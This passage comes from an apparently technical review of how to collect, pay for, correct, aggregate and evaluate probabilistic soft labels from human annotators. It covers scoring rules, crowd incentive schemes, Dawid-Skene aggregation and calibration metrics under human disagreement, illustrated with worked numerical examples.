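No experiment has established which elicitation method works best, and nobody can spend a day on each of 10,000 photographs. But some of the steps take little time. Annotators can decide which classes are plausible before they see any numbers, and they can practise on an item with a known answer. Practice matters because written instructions may not be enough. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried a method in which experts work separately, it emailed them detailed instructions. The experts' answers showed that they had either not read the instructions or not understood them.

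### How the errors look in a labelling task

The most detailed evidence from labelling comes from CUB-S, a set of full probabilities that Collins and colleagues collected for photographs of birds. They recruited 89 people through Prolific. Each person described two photographs, covering all 28 groups of features in CUB, such as wing colour and beak shape, for a total of 4,984 annotations. The team's models had repeatedly got about half of the photographs wrong. Participants earned $9 an hour plus a bonus that everyone received, so giving more accurate probabilities did not increase their pay.

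Participants used UElic, an interface that shows a photograph, one group of features and all the options in that group. They selected only the options they thought plausible and dragged a bar to show the probability of each, so they did not have to enter a number for every option.

Collins and colleagues measured each person's expected calibration error over all the options, not just the most likely one. They took the correct answers to be the average of the original CUB annotations over all birds of the same species, which they stress is only an approximation. If a bird's tail is out of view, an annotator who honestly spreads her probability over several tail shapes may look miscalibrated because other photographs of the species show the tail clearly.

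Most of the participants were reasonably well calibrated and a few were very poorly calibrated. But the measure makes them look better calibrated than they were, because it includes many easy zeros, such as the probability that a bird is purple. Suppose a feature has ten options, exactly one of which is right, and an annotator always puts 100% on one option and zero on the other nine. If she is right only 60% of the time, the error on her chosen options is 0.40. But her zeros are wrong only 4.4% of the time, and they make up nine tenths of her numbers. Her overall error is therefore 0.9 × 0.044 + 0.1 × 0.40, or 0.08, which looks low even though she is badly overconfident.

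On average, participants understated small probabilities and overstated large ones, compared with how often the options were right. Collins and colleagues think that people were saving effort. Someone who sees several possible colours may select only one or two, leaving the others at zero, and someone who is nearly sure may round up to 100. For example, participants rarely selected the obscure colour "buff", even when it was appropriate. The most common values entered were 0 and 100, which fits this account. Another peak at 50, where UElic's bars start, looks like anchoring or a failure to move the bar.

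The explanation is plausible, but the study did not compare UElic with another interface, and the team says it cannot tell whether the interface caused the bias. There is some reason to suspect it did, because the bias in CUB-S is the opposite of the one O'Hagan describes, in which people give too much probability to unlikely categories. His participants had to give a number for every category, whereas in UElic an option that people ignored stayed at zero. If this difference is the cause, the form's design determines the direction of the error, and a pilot that tries both forms on items with known answers would show which error is smaller.

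### Why a proper scoring rule rewards honesty

Some rules for paying annotators for good probabilities reward them for exaggerating. Suppose an annotator believes that a photograph shows a coyote with probability 0.7, a wolf with 0.2 and a dog with 0.1. The designer knows the answer and reduces the annotator's bonus by the quadratic loss (the Brier score for one item), which compares the reported probabilities with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others.

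Call her belief in class k pₖ and her report qₖ. From her point of view, class k is right with probability pₖ, which costs (1 − qₖ)², and wrong with probability 1 − pₖ, which costs qₖ². Her expected loss for that class is:

pₖ(1 − qₖ)² + (1 − pₖ)qₖ² = pₖ(1 − pₖ) + (qₖ − pₖ)²

She can't change pₖ(1 − pₖ), because it depends only on her beliefs. The remaining term is zero if she reports what she believes and positive otherwise. Summed over the classes, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.46. Claiming certainty in coyote adds 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, which brings the loss to 0.60. This scoring rule is strictly proper, meaning that people expect a lower loss from reporting their true beliefs than from any other report. Cross-entropy is also strictly proper.

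A linear rule, in which the loss is 1 minus the probability the annotator gave to the right class, does not encourage calibrated answers, even though it looks just as fair. The table compares the two rules.

| Her report (coyote, wolf, dog) | Expected quadratic loss | Expected linear loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 (honest) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.405 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

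Under the linear rule, every point of probability that she moves from wolf to coyote gains her 0.7 and loses her 0.2, no matter how much she has already moved. She therefore scores best by putting all her probability on coyote, so the designer receives a hard label.

Even a proper scoring rule only rewards people for reporting what they believe. An annotator who believes she is 90% sure, but is right 75% of the time, will keep reporting 90% until something changes her mind. The incentive can also be very small. Suppose the bonus for each photograph is one cent, minus half the loss. The annotator in the earlier example expects 0.77 cents if she reports honestly and 0.70 cents if she claims certainty. At $9 an hour, the difference is worth less than a third of a second of her time, so she earns more by leaving out her probabilities for the wolf and the dog if that gets her to the next photograph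 a second sooner.

Higher stakes do not clearly help. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Sieber (1974) in which students assigned probabilities to all four answers to each question on a class exam, under a proper scoring rule. Among students whose grade did not depend on the score, 77% of responses put all the probability on one answer. Among students whose grade did, 90% of responses did so, and calibration appeared worse, though there were too few other responses to be sure.

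### Payment schemes for crowds

Schemes designed for crowd work avoid asking for exact probabilities. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) let workers skip questions and base the bonus on a few hidden questions with known answers. Their example has three such questions and a bonus that starts at 10 cents. Each right answer doubles the bonus, a skipped question leaves it unchanged, and one wrong answer reduces it to zero.

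If a right answer doubles a worker's bonus, a wrong answer reduces it to zero, and a skip leaves it unchanged, then answering multiplies her expected bonus by 2p, where p is her probability of being right. She should therefore answer when she is more than 50% sure. For a threshold of 75%, each right answer should multiply the bonus by 1/0.75, or about 1.33.

The harshness limits what people can expect to earn by guessing. On questions with two options, a worker who guesses at random can expect 10 cents out of a possible 80. A scheme that adds up a separate reward for each question can also make people skip at the right point, but the same guesser can expect 40 cents. Shah and Zhou prove that theirs is the only scheme that both gives workers the right incentive and pays the minimum to anyone whose attempted answers to the known questions are all wrong.

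They tested it on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with nine tasks involving images, text and speech. For each task, 35 workers used an ordinary form with a fixed payment per right answer, 35 could skip questions, and 35 could also choose between confidence levels such as "moderately sure" and "absolutely sure". Both new versions had much lower error rates on the questions workers attempted, for similar or lower pay. Skipping the hard questions could explain those lower rates, but when the team took majority votes among 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks, the version with skipping also usually had fewer wrong labels, often half as many or fewer.

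The workers who got the new payments also got new forms, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the money. Skipping works better for collecting clean hard labels than soft labels, because a skipped question shows only that the worker's confidence was below the threshold, not which classes she was considering. The version with confidence levels keeps more information, and as expected, answers with higher stated confidence were more often right.

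Shah and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of payment when they tested their rule for paying people who tick several classes. They ran three experiments, on languages, animals and textures, with over 200 workers in each. Some workers could tick several answers for a fixed bonus, and others used the same form under the payment rule. In all three experiments, the two groups differed significantly in the number of ticks and the correctness of their answers, taken together. The rule therefore changed how people answered, but the study did not test whether it improved the labels produced by combining several workers' answers.

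The same paper offers a gentler rule, under which one mistake doesn't wipe out the whole bonus. Workers receive one point for ticking the right class and lose σ points for every tick. Ticking a class with probability p gains p − σ points on average, so a worker does best by ticking every class she thinks is more likely than σ, and her ticks show which classes those are. If σ is 0.15, someone with beliefs of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 should tick two classes. The rule is supported by a proof but hasn't been tested in an experiment.

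Betting is another way to make people think about their confidence. *Eliciting Confidence for Improving Crowdsourced Audio Annotations* (Méndez Méndez, Cartwright and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of labelling sound recordings: with no question about confidence, with a simple question, and with a bet. For yes-or-no labels, the simple question and the bet both produced better annotations than not asking. Combining soft labels instead of hard ones also matched the quality of ten annotators with fewer people. These results support asking about confidence, but they don't justify building a betting system, since the simple question helped too.

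### Asking what other people would answer

Scoring and payment rules usually need some known answers. When there are none, a designer can ask annotators to predict what others will say. The best-known method is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004. People give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be, and the method favours answers that turn out more common than predicted. Suppose 40% of annotators say coyote and 60% say wolf, but on average they predicted 20% and 80%. The method favours coyote, which may be more common than predicted because people who recognise a coyote also know that most people don't. Shah and colleagues note that schemes without known answers can generally give only weaker guarantees.

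Predicting other people's choices can also be useful in itself. In Chung and colleagues' study of facial expressions, it worked better than giving one's own view only when workers ticked a set of plausible labels. It did not help when they picked a single label, ranked the labels or divided tokens among them. The researchers scored responses against other workers' answers, which is what workers making predictions were asked to estimate.

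If the photograph has one right answer, a prediction about other people may be the wrong thing to collect. An expert who is certain that an animal is a coyote may still expect 60% of crowd workers to call it a wolf. She should put 100% on coyote if asked for her own belief, but 60% on wolf if asked to predict the crowd's answers. Collins and colleagues mentioned other workers in the CIFAR-10S instructions, hoping to get more representative answers, so they may have collected a mixture of personal beliefs and predictions. Predictions about others are suitable if a model is meant to reproduce the range of human opinion, but annotators' own beliefs are needed if it is meant to identify the animal.

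### Practice with feedback

Payment does not correct an honest but mistaken belief about one's own accuracy. An alternative is to show people how often they are right. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that training improved calibration, and that three sessions produced the same pattern as a longer course. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite well on some tasks before training.

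An older experiment on hearing is closer to labelling. Clarke (1960), as Lichtenstein and colleagues describe it, played one of five words mixed with noise, and listeners chose the word and rated their confidence on a scale of probabilities. They took twelve practice tests of 75 items each, scored their own results after each test, and could then adjust their ratings. With this feedback, all five listeners became well calibrated on average, but they didn't learn to tell hard words from easy ones. They were still overconfident about words that were hard to make out and underconfident about words that were easy.

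That limits what training can do for soft labels, which are supposed to distinguish doubtful items from clear ones. Training should use items from the same task, and feedback should separate hard items from easy ones. Twelve tests of 75 items may also be more training than a crowd worker's whole contribution justifies, but they can be worthwhile for an annotator who will label thousands of scans.

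Training can improve calibration by raising accuracy or by lowering confidence. In one study in Lichtenstein and colleagues' review, people judged personality-test profiles, and both kinds of improvement occurred. One group trained for accuracy, and its accuracy rose from 67% to 73% while its confidence stayed at 78%. Another trained for calibration, and its confidence fell from 78% to 74% while its accuracy hardly moved. If the designer can choose, training for accuracy is worth more, because reducing doubt about the right class is more useful than describing that doubt well.

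### Correcting the numbers afterwards

If people's errors are regular, the designer can correct their stated probabilities afterwards without changing how they answer. Shuford and Brown proposed a simple way to do this in 1975. They plotted how often a person was right at each stated probability, fitted a straight line, and used it to convert later answers. Suppose someone answering two-option questions is right 75% of the time when she states 90%, and 50% of the time when she states 50%. The line through these points converts her 70% to about 63% and her 100% to about 81%.

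With more classes, the designer can apply a form of temperature scaling to people's answers by taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to sum to one. This turns 90% and 10% into 75% and 25%, and it turns 70%, 20% and 10% into 52%, 28% and 20%. The square root of zero is zero, so this method can't fix the most common fault in CUB-S, where people left out plausible options. To fix that, the designer has to move some probability to the options annotators didn't select, based on how often such options turn out to be right.

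Measuring how well calibrated one person is takes many questions with known answers. If she gives 20 answers with 90% confidence and 15 are right, her accuracy is 75%, with a margin of error of about 19 percentage points either way. With 200 answers, the margin is still six points. CUB-S participants saw two birds each, so a designer with data like that can only estimate one correction for everybody, even though the participants varied widely. Individual corrections are realistic for a small team of regular annotators.

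The known items must also be as hard as the rest. Designers tend to choose items with obvious answers because they trust those answers. People are often underconfident on such items, and a correction learned from them could raise people's confidence on hard items, where it is already too high.

Collins and colleagues leave correcting each person's answers using a small amount of their own data to future work, so there is little evidence that it improves labels. Cooke's method, a related one from expert elicitation, keeps each expert's probabilities but gives more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers. O'Hagan reports that these weights beat equal weights in analyses of past applications, but the analyses tested them on other questions with known answers, not on the quantities the experts had met to judge.

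### Are numbers worth asking for?

Researchers disagree about whether annotators should give numerical probabilities. Shah and Zhou prefer a few levels, such as "moderately sure", because people's perception is coarse and people are more comfortable answering this way. They also cite experiments in which people were more consistent when comparing two items than when giving each a number. Signal detection researchers, who study how people pick out faint signals from noise, stopped using probability scales once it was clear that categories described in words worked just as well for their purpose.

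However, they only needed to know which answers people were surer of, whereas a soft label needs a numerical value, even for "moderately sure".

Collins and colleagues argue that poor calibration is no reason to stop asking for probabilities, because some people are well calibrated and forcing someone to express certainty that she doesn't have may be worse. The quadratic loss supports their argument, at least when the alternative is a hard label. If an annotator states 90% on a question with two options and is right 75% of the time, her overconfidence adds 2 × 0.15², or 0.045, to the expected loss. Recording her answer as a hard label adds 2 × 0.25², or 0.125, nearly three times as much.

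Levels in words are a stronger alternative, because the designer can measure how often answers at each level are right. If answers marked "moderately sure" are right 75% of the time on known items, the designer can assign them a probability of 0.75. This ignores variation within a level. Suppose that half of those answers come from items where annotators are right 60% of the time and half from items where they are right 90% of the time. Every label is then off by 0.15, which again gives a loss of 0.045. On these figures, grouping quite different cases under one measured level does no more damage than ordinary overconfidence does when annotators give numbers.

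Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, go further and argue that efforts to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. Subjectivists treat a probability as a degree of belief, with no correct value outside the person's head for it to match. That may be a fair objection to grading someone's beliefs. But a designer who trains a model on annotators' probabilities needs them to match how often the answers are right. The designer can correct the numbers without asking the annotators to change their beliefs.

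A sensible default is to have annotators rate their confidence in a single answer using three or four levels described in words. Each level's numerical value can be set by measuring how often answers at that level are correct on items of similar difficulty whose answers are known. Asking for numbers directly is easier to justify when the same annotators work long enough to receive feedback, as weather forecasters do, or when the model needs data on how doubt is divided among several classes.

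## Turning answers into targets for training and testing

A training procedure needs a number for every class, but annotators rarely supply all of them. The designer has to fill in the missing numbers, combine the annotators' answers and choose a loss. The designer also has to decide how to build the test labels, and this choice can change which model appears better.

### Filling in the missing probability

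Suppose an annotator looks at a CIFAR-10 photograph and assigns 70% to truck and 20% to automobile. Collins and colleagues compare two rules for distributing the remaining 10%. One spreads it evenly over the other eight classes, giving each 1.25%. The other spreads it evenly over only the classes the annotator hasn't ruled out. If she has ruled out six of the eight, the remaining two, say ship and airplane, get 5% each.

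A designer could also scale the annotator's two numbers up until they sum to 100%. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) instead keep the first number and give the rest of the 100% to the second choice.

| Rule | Truck | Automobile | Ship, airplane | Six excluded classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over unnamed classes | 70% | 20% | 1.25% each | 1.25% each |
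| Spread evenly over classes not excluded | 70% | 20% | 5% each | 0 |
| Scale up the stated numbers | 77.8% | 22.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Give the remainder to the second choice | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0 |

The rules differ most when the annotator's top two choices are both wrong. If the photograph shows a ship, a model that reproduces the label exactly has a cross-entropy loss of 4.4 under the even spread, 3.0 when the label uses the exclusions, and infinity under the other two rules. A label that uses the exclusions also gives an infinite loss if the photograph shows a frog and the annotator ruled out frogs. Exclusions are therefore worth using only if annotators rarely rule out the right class, which the designer can check on items with known answers. With the CIFAR-10S answers, the two rules that Collins and colleagues compared gave similar results on most measures.

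An annotator's probabilities can add up to 100% and still seem incomplete. She might give truck 80% and automobile 20%, then rule out six of the other eight classes but say nothing about ship and airplane. Collins and colleagues assume that annotators give such classes some chance, so they reserve a small share of the probability for them. They tested seven sizes of reserve, from zero to 40%, on held-out data and chose 10%. Truck then falls to 72%, automobile falls to 18%, and ship and airplane get 5% each.

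The annotator may have forgotten to tick two boxes, in which case the reserve represents doubt she never had. Finding the reserve size that works best on held-out data doesn't show whether she had that doubt, because a reserve can also help by making an overconfident model more cautious.

### What "unsure" is worth

When annotators mark classes instead of giving percentages, each kind of mark needs a weight. In their digit study, Pavlovic and colleagues gave "yes" a weight of 1 and tried both 1 and 0.5 for "unsure". They scaled each annotator's weights to sum to 1, then averaged over annotators. Here is how that works for three people looking at a digit that could be a 7 or a 1.

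| Annotator's marks | 7 and 1, if "unsure" counts 1 | 7 and 1, if "unsure" counts 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to 7, no to 1 | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| Yes to 7, unsure about 1 | 50%, 50% | 67%, 33% |
| Unsure about both | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Average | 67%, 33% | 72%, 28% |

Dividing by the total can erase an annotator's doubt. If she marks 7 as "unsure" and says no to everything else, 7 gets 100% whatever weight "unsure" has, because any weight divided by itself is 1. A label in the study could therefore look unanimous even though some annotators had doubts. To keep her doubt, the designer could put half of her probability on 7 and the rest on a "not a digit" class.

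The designer should make each annotator's label sum to 100% before averaging the labels. Otherwise, an annotator who leaves half of her probability unassigned counts half as much as one who claims to be certain.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

A plain average gives careful and careless annotators equal weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard alternative. Its model assumes that every item has one true class and describes each annotator by a table of error rates, such as how often they answer "wolf" when the truth is "coyote". Neither the classes nor the error rates are known at the start, so the method can begin with the majority votes and estimate each annotator's error rates against them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each class for each item, and repeats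 both steps until the estimates stabilize.

Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and coyotes and wolves are equally common. The first says coyote and the other two say wolf. These answers have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the animal is a coyote and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is a wolf. The model therefore assigns coyote a probability of 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, although coyote got only a third of the votes.

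Estimating each annotator's reliability is a good way to combine answers when each item has one right answer, annotators differ in skill, and each has labelled many items that others labelled too. The earlier study of animal photographs, where estimating reliability raised accuracy by about four points, met all three conditions. The standard model also assumes that annotators err independently, so if most people mistake the same coyote for a wolf, their agreement counts as strong evidence that it is a wolf.

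If disagreement is legitimate, the method discards the information the designer wanted. Suppose ten annotators, each with an estimated accuracy of 70%, judge whether a remark is offensive, and seven say yes. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the model assigns "offensive" a probability of 97%. If 70 of 100 say yes, it is practically certain. More votes should bring more certainty about what a blurred photograph shows, but here the designer wanted to know what share of people take offence, and the 70% vote share was already the right answer. The model also lowers its estimate of the three dissenters' reliability, so their views count for less on other items. If they share a background that makes them notice insults others miss, the labels will gradually stop reflecting that group's views.

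A designer who cannot tell whether a question has a single right answer can still remove annotators who fail attention checks or contradict themselves on repeated items, because both are signs of carelessness in either case.

### Adding confidence and second choices

Wu and colleagues tested what confidence ratings, second choices and agreement between annotators each add to a label. They used 3,221 tweets, sorted into four classes by their stance on COVID-19 vaccines, and 1,480 articles debunking COVID-19 disinformation, sorted into ten topics. Each tweet had at most three annotators and each article at most six. Annotators had rated their confidence, and the team converted the ratings to probabilities between 0.6 and 1. It also collected 569 second choices for the tweets, though not from the original annotators.

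The table shows macro F1, where higher is better, and expected calibration error. F1 for a class combines the share of the class's items that the model labels correctly with the share of items the model assigns to the class that belong there. Macro F1 is the average of these scores over all classes.

| Training labels | Tweets, F1 | Tweets, calibration error | Articles, F1 | Articles, calibration error |
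|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.2 | 0.237 | 67.1 | 0.211 |
| Dawid–Skene soft labels | 71.7 | 0.162 | 19.6 | not given |
| Soft labels, 0.7 on every choice | 71.0 | 0.171 | 68.2 | 0.160 |
| Hard labels, votes weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 0.198 | 69.0 | 0.190 |
| Soft labels from confidence | 73.7 | 0.107 | 71.1 | 0.096 |
| Confidence and second choices | 74.5 | 0.106 | not collected | |
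| All available answers, adjusted for agreement | 75.2 | 0.099 | 70.4 | 0.118 |

Even with hard labels, using confidence ratings raised F1 by 2.9 points on the tweets and 1.9 on the articles. Soft labels based on confidence raised F1 by another 0.6 and 2.1 points, with roughly half the calibration error. Second choices added 0.8 points when combined with confidence, but without confidence they lowered the score from 71.0 to 70.7. Scores varied widely between test folds, so differences this small may be due to chance. The team chose its method for converting ratings to probabilities because it gave the best classification results, which may make the confidence-based labels look better than they would on a new task.

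The Dawid–Skene labels probably collapsed on the articles because the model had too many error rates to estimate from 1,480 articles. With ten classes, it has 90 error rates to estimate for each annotator, compared with 12 for four classes. Wu and colleagues also blame the number of classes and the small sample, and they suggest that smoothing the estimates might have helped.

Their own adjustment for agreement improved the tweet labels but not the article labels. They attribute this to too little overlap between annotators, but the formula may also be a cause. It starts by treating all C classes as equally likely and turns a stated confidence c into c / (c + (C − 1)(1 − c)). A confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.75 with four classes and only 0.5 with ten. An annotator who says 90% has presumably already considered the alternatives, so the formula discounts her answer for them a second time. A further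 step raises the number again for annotators whose answers others tend to share, but the paper acknowledges that this makes poor annotators look reliable when they make the same mistakes.

Annotators had labelled the test items with high confidence and agreed on most of them. The results therefore show that recording doubt in training can help a model with clear items, but they provide little evidence about whether the model reproduces people's doubt on unclear ones.

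### One extra fact about the other classes

Sometimes the hard labels already exist and the designer can afford only one more piece of information per item. Sugiyama and Uchida (2025), in *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes*, worked out what that information should be. They build a soft label as a mixture:

soft label = λ × hard label + (1 − λ) × added distribution

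The added distribution could put all its weight on the most likely alternative, for example, and λ sets how much the hard label counts. They measure the label's error as its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution. Let t be the true probability of the hard-labelled class and s the probability that the soft label gives it. They prove that the error is the sum of two terms:

- (1 − t) × the divergence between the true and the labelled proportions of the other classes
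- t log(t/s) + (1 − t) log((1 − t)/(1 − s))

The added distribution alone determines the proportions of the other classes. For a given distribution, the right λ removes the error in the hard-labelled class's probability. The next table applies the formula to the truck photograph, assuming the true probabilities are 70% truck, 20% automobile, 5% ship and 5% airplane.

| Soft label | Error from the other classes | Error from truck's probability | Total |
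|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 90%, the rest spread evenly over nine classes | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Truck 70%, the rest spread evenly over nine classes | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Truck 90%, the rest in the true proportions | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

In this example, knowing what else the photograph might show helps more than knowing exactly how likely "truck" is. Sugiyama and Uchida go further and conclude that the essential information is about the other classes, not about confidence in the hard label. Their formula doesn't quite support this, because the designer needs a good confidence estimate to set λ. It shows that the two kinds of information serve different purposes, and which is more useful depends on the item.

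They also prove an upper limit on the trained model's error. With accurate labels, the excess over the best possible model's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training items, so halving it takes four times as many items. Inaccurate labels add two parts to this excess. One shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many items, and the other does not shrink as n grows.

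In their experiments, the added fact was either the most likely other class or the two most likely, weighted equally, and λ was always 0.9. They used eight datasets, four of images and four of other measurements, with between 500 and 10,000 training items. Both versions gave higher accuracy than hard labels, label smoothing and self-distillation (training a second model on the first one's outputs) on every dataset and at every training-set size. Training on the full true distribution was the only method that did better. Adding two classes generally worked better for images, while adding one was as good or better for the other data.

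The researchers used no annotators. They trained a network on each dataset, treated its outputs as the true distribution and took the added classes from it, so these were always right. They also drew the hard labels at random from that distribution. A photograph with the truck's probabilities would therefore be labelled "automobile" one time in five, and the added class would then be truck. Some of the gain may come from added classes partly correcting wrong labels. A person's second choice can also do this, but only when it is right.

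The theory also fits the experiments less well than it seems to. A network's output gives every class some probability, but a label with one added class gives zero probability to the other eight classes of CIFAR-10. This makes the divergence infinite, and with it the upper limit on the model's error. Parts of the proof also work with the Hellinger distance, which stays finite. The idea is still worth testing with people because the question takes so little effort to answer. After choosing a class, the annotator names the next most likely one, even if she is fairly sure of her choice.

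### Averaging annotators or training on one at a time

When several annotators label each item, the designer can train on the average of their labels or sample one annotator's label at a time, as in de-aggregated training. With cross-entropy loss, both methods train the model towards the same target, whether the annotators gave single votes or soft labels.

Any difference must come from the randomness of the draws. Models trained on CIFAR-10S did slightly better with de-aggregated labels, and Peterson and colleagues suggest that more varied gradients may help. But when there are many annotators, the draws leave some labels out. Collins and colleagues trained for 65 passes through the data. Over that many passes, each label is drawn about 11 times if an image has six annotators, but about 28% of the labels are never drawn if it has 51.

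Collins and colleagues also cite *To Aggregate or Not?* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) as evidence for de-aggregated training, but that paper makes a different comparison. Its "separate" method averages the loss over all of an item's labels, which under cross-entropy is the same as training on a soft label. The paper compares this with training on a single hard label, taken from a majority vote or a method like Dawid and Skene's. Wei and colleagues find that keeping the labels separate is better when annotators are few or make many mistakes.

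Majority voting removes a larger share of errors when annotators are more accurate. If three annotators are each independently wrong 20% of the time on a question with two answers, their majority is wrong 10.4% of the time, so voting removes nearly half of the errors. If each is wrong 40% of the time, the majority is still wrong 35.2% of the time, so voting removes few errors but still hides which items caused disagreement. Under the ordinary loss, Wei and colleagues' condition for preferring separate labels gets harder to meet as the number of items grows, because more items average out random variation but don't remove the errors in the labels. Their theory compares worst-case bounds, so it indicates whether each factor favors voting or separate labels, but not the point at which one becomes better than the other.

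Elaborate methods may not be necessary. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes an extensive comparison from 2025 in which soft labels and separate annotations both beat more complex approaches. Averaging the answers is a reasonable default because it uses every answer and is easy to inspect. Training on separate annotations requires no extra data collection if the dataset keeps each individual answer.

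### Losses for candidate sets

A candidate set can also become a soft label with equal weight on each class, but this may teach the model something the annotator did not mean. Suppose she marks truck and automobile because one of them must be right and she can't tell which. An alternative loss takes the negative logarithm of the set's total probability, −log(q_truck + q_automobile), where q is the model's probability for each class. The table compares the two approaches.

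| Model's probabilities (truck, automobile, all others) | Loss with equal weights | Loss on the set's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.11 |

Equal weights penalize the model for favoring "truck", even if it has learned from thousands of similar photographs that the vehicle is one. The loss on the total does not, which is an advantage if the vehicle has one true class and the designer wants the model to predict it. But it is the wrong loss for a model that should express the annotator's doubt, because the model can give either class a probability of 99% without penalty.

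The loss on the total also depends heavily on coverage. Wang and colleagues tested CC, a method that uses this loss, on both versions of their PLCIFAR10 sets. When each set combined everyone's ticks, CC's accuracy was 80.7%, about six points better than averaging the loss over the set. When each set was the largest from a single worker, which missed the right answer far more often, CC's accuracy was 71.8%, about three points worse than averaging. PRODEN, which shifts weight within the set during training, beat CC on both versions and seems the best starting point of the three, at least when several people have contributed to each set.

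Wang and colleagues also suggest a way to choose training settings without any known answers. The designer holds back some candidate sets from training and picks the settings for which the model's top class most often falls inside those sets. For most methods, this worked about as well as choosing settings by true accuracy.

### Choosing the test labels

A model can look worse on hard test labels and better on soft ones. The choice of test labels therefore deserves as much thought as the training target, but Plank found that most papers introducing methods for learning from human label variation still test them against hard labels.

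In *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026), models trained on soft labels classified 50.9% of manuscript pages correctly on average, against 53.4% for models trained on hard labels. All four soft-label runs scored below all three hard-label runs, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time. But soft labels brought the models closer to an expert's judgement of regional style. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two, a symmetric relative of Kullback-Leibler divergence, fell from 0.290 to about 0.2, although only one of two repeated runs showed a statistically significant improvement. Someone who needs one answer per page might prefer the hard-label model, while a historian who wants to know which styles are plausible would have reason to prefer the soft-label model.

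Scoring models on the same images but with different test labels can reverse their ranking. On the disputed synthetic digits, as described earlier, LeNet matched the human majority more often when trained on human labels than when trained on generated labels. Against the generated labels, it scored 59% after training on human labels and 88% after training on generated labels.

Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, found similar reversals with medical images. A common score for models that detect disease in such images is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose 100%, 60%, 40% and 0% of experts see a disease in four scans. One model ranks the scans in that order, and another ranks them 60%, 100%, 0%, 40%. If a majority vote decides which scans are positive,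 both models rank the two positive scans above the two negative ones and get a perfect score of 1. A soft version of the score, which counts the 60% scan, for example, as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative, gives the first model 0.84 and the second 0.64.

Lionetti and colleagues compared four networks on nine tasks from three collections of images. The soft score changed which network came first on several tasks, and its rankings varied less when the team resampled the annotations. These results are a good reason to report both scores, but a stable ranking is not necessarily the right one, and nobody has yet tested whether patients would benefit.

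### Why the usual calibration error fails where people disagree

Expected calibration error has a deeper problem than the choice between two reasonable rankings. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) starts from the requirement that a model that predicts exactly how people will vote should count as perfectly calibrated. Expected calibration error fails this requirement. In the earlier 62/25/13 example, a model that matches the vote shares gets a worse score than one that overstates the agreement.

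They confirmed this on ChaosNLI. The perfect copy had a calibration error of 0.25, which means that the average majority was 75%. RoBERTa, a language model that agreed with the majority on only 74% of items, had a better score of 0.14. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's error to 0.03, a nearly perfect score, but the average distance between its probabilities and the vote shares only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. The scaling led to fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer that closely matched people's votes.

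Baan and colleagues propose three replacements. The first compares the entropy, or spread, of the model's probabilities with that of the annotators' votes. The second measures whether the model ranks the classes in the same order as the annotators do. The third and strictest is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. If a model gives three classes probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and the annotators split 62/25/13, the distance is 0.36.

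They call this distance a proper scoring rule, but it is only safe to treat it as one when each item has many votes. With a single vote, it equals 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the chosen class, which is the linear rule that rewards exaggeration. A few votes only partly solve the problem. If 70% of people would choose A over B and five of them vote on each item, the median result is four votes for A, so a model gets the lowest expected distance by assigning A a probability of 80%. The Brier score does not have this flaw, so it is a better choice for test sets with few annotators.

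The direction of Kullback-Leibler divergence also matters. Singh and colleagues compute it from the human distribution to the model's, which heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to a class that people chose. That is a good reason for their choice, but they overstate the problem with the reverse direction when they write that, for a 60/30/10 split, it favours a model that is certain of the first class. That model scores 0.51 in the reverse direction, which is worse than the zero an exact match scores in either direction. Their headline result is that soft labels reduced the divergence by 32% on average, but their table gives reductions of 32% for photographs, 13% for inference and 16% for politeness, which average 20%.

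The usual calibration error still measures what a user needs to know when each item has one true answer and the designer can get it from a better source than the annotators' votes, such as a biopsy or a sharper photograph. The majority vote is a poor substitute for that source on the items where calibration matters most. If the model should predict how people will answer, the test labels should be vote shares from as many people as the designer can afford, ideally different people from those who labelled the training data. Those labels should not include reserves or redistributed probability, because a model could then score better by learning the designer's rule for filling gaps.

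## Dividing the budget between items, annotators and richer answers

A designer with a fixed budget can buy more items, more annotators per item or more detail in each answer. In the CIFAR-10S comparison, six full answers per photograph at 32 seconds each worked about as well as 51 plain votes at 1.8 seconds each, but took roughly twice as long in total. At $9 an hour, the full answers cost 48 cents per photograph and the votes cost 23 cents. One full answer costs as much as about 18 votes.

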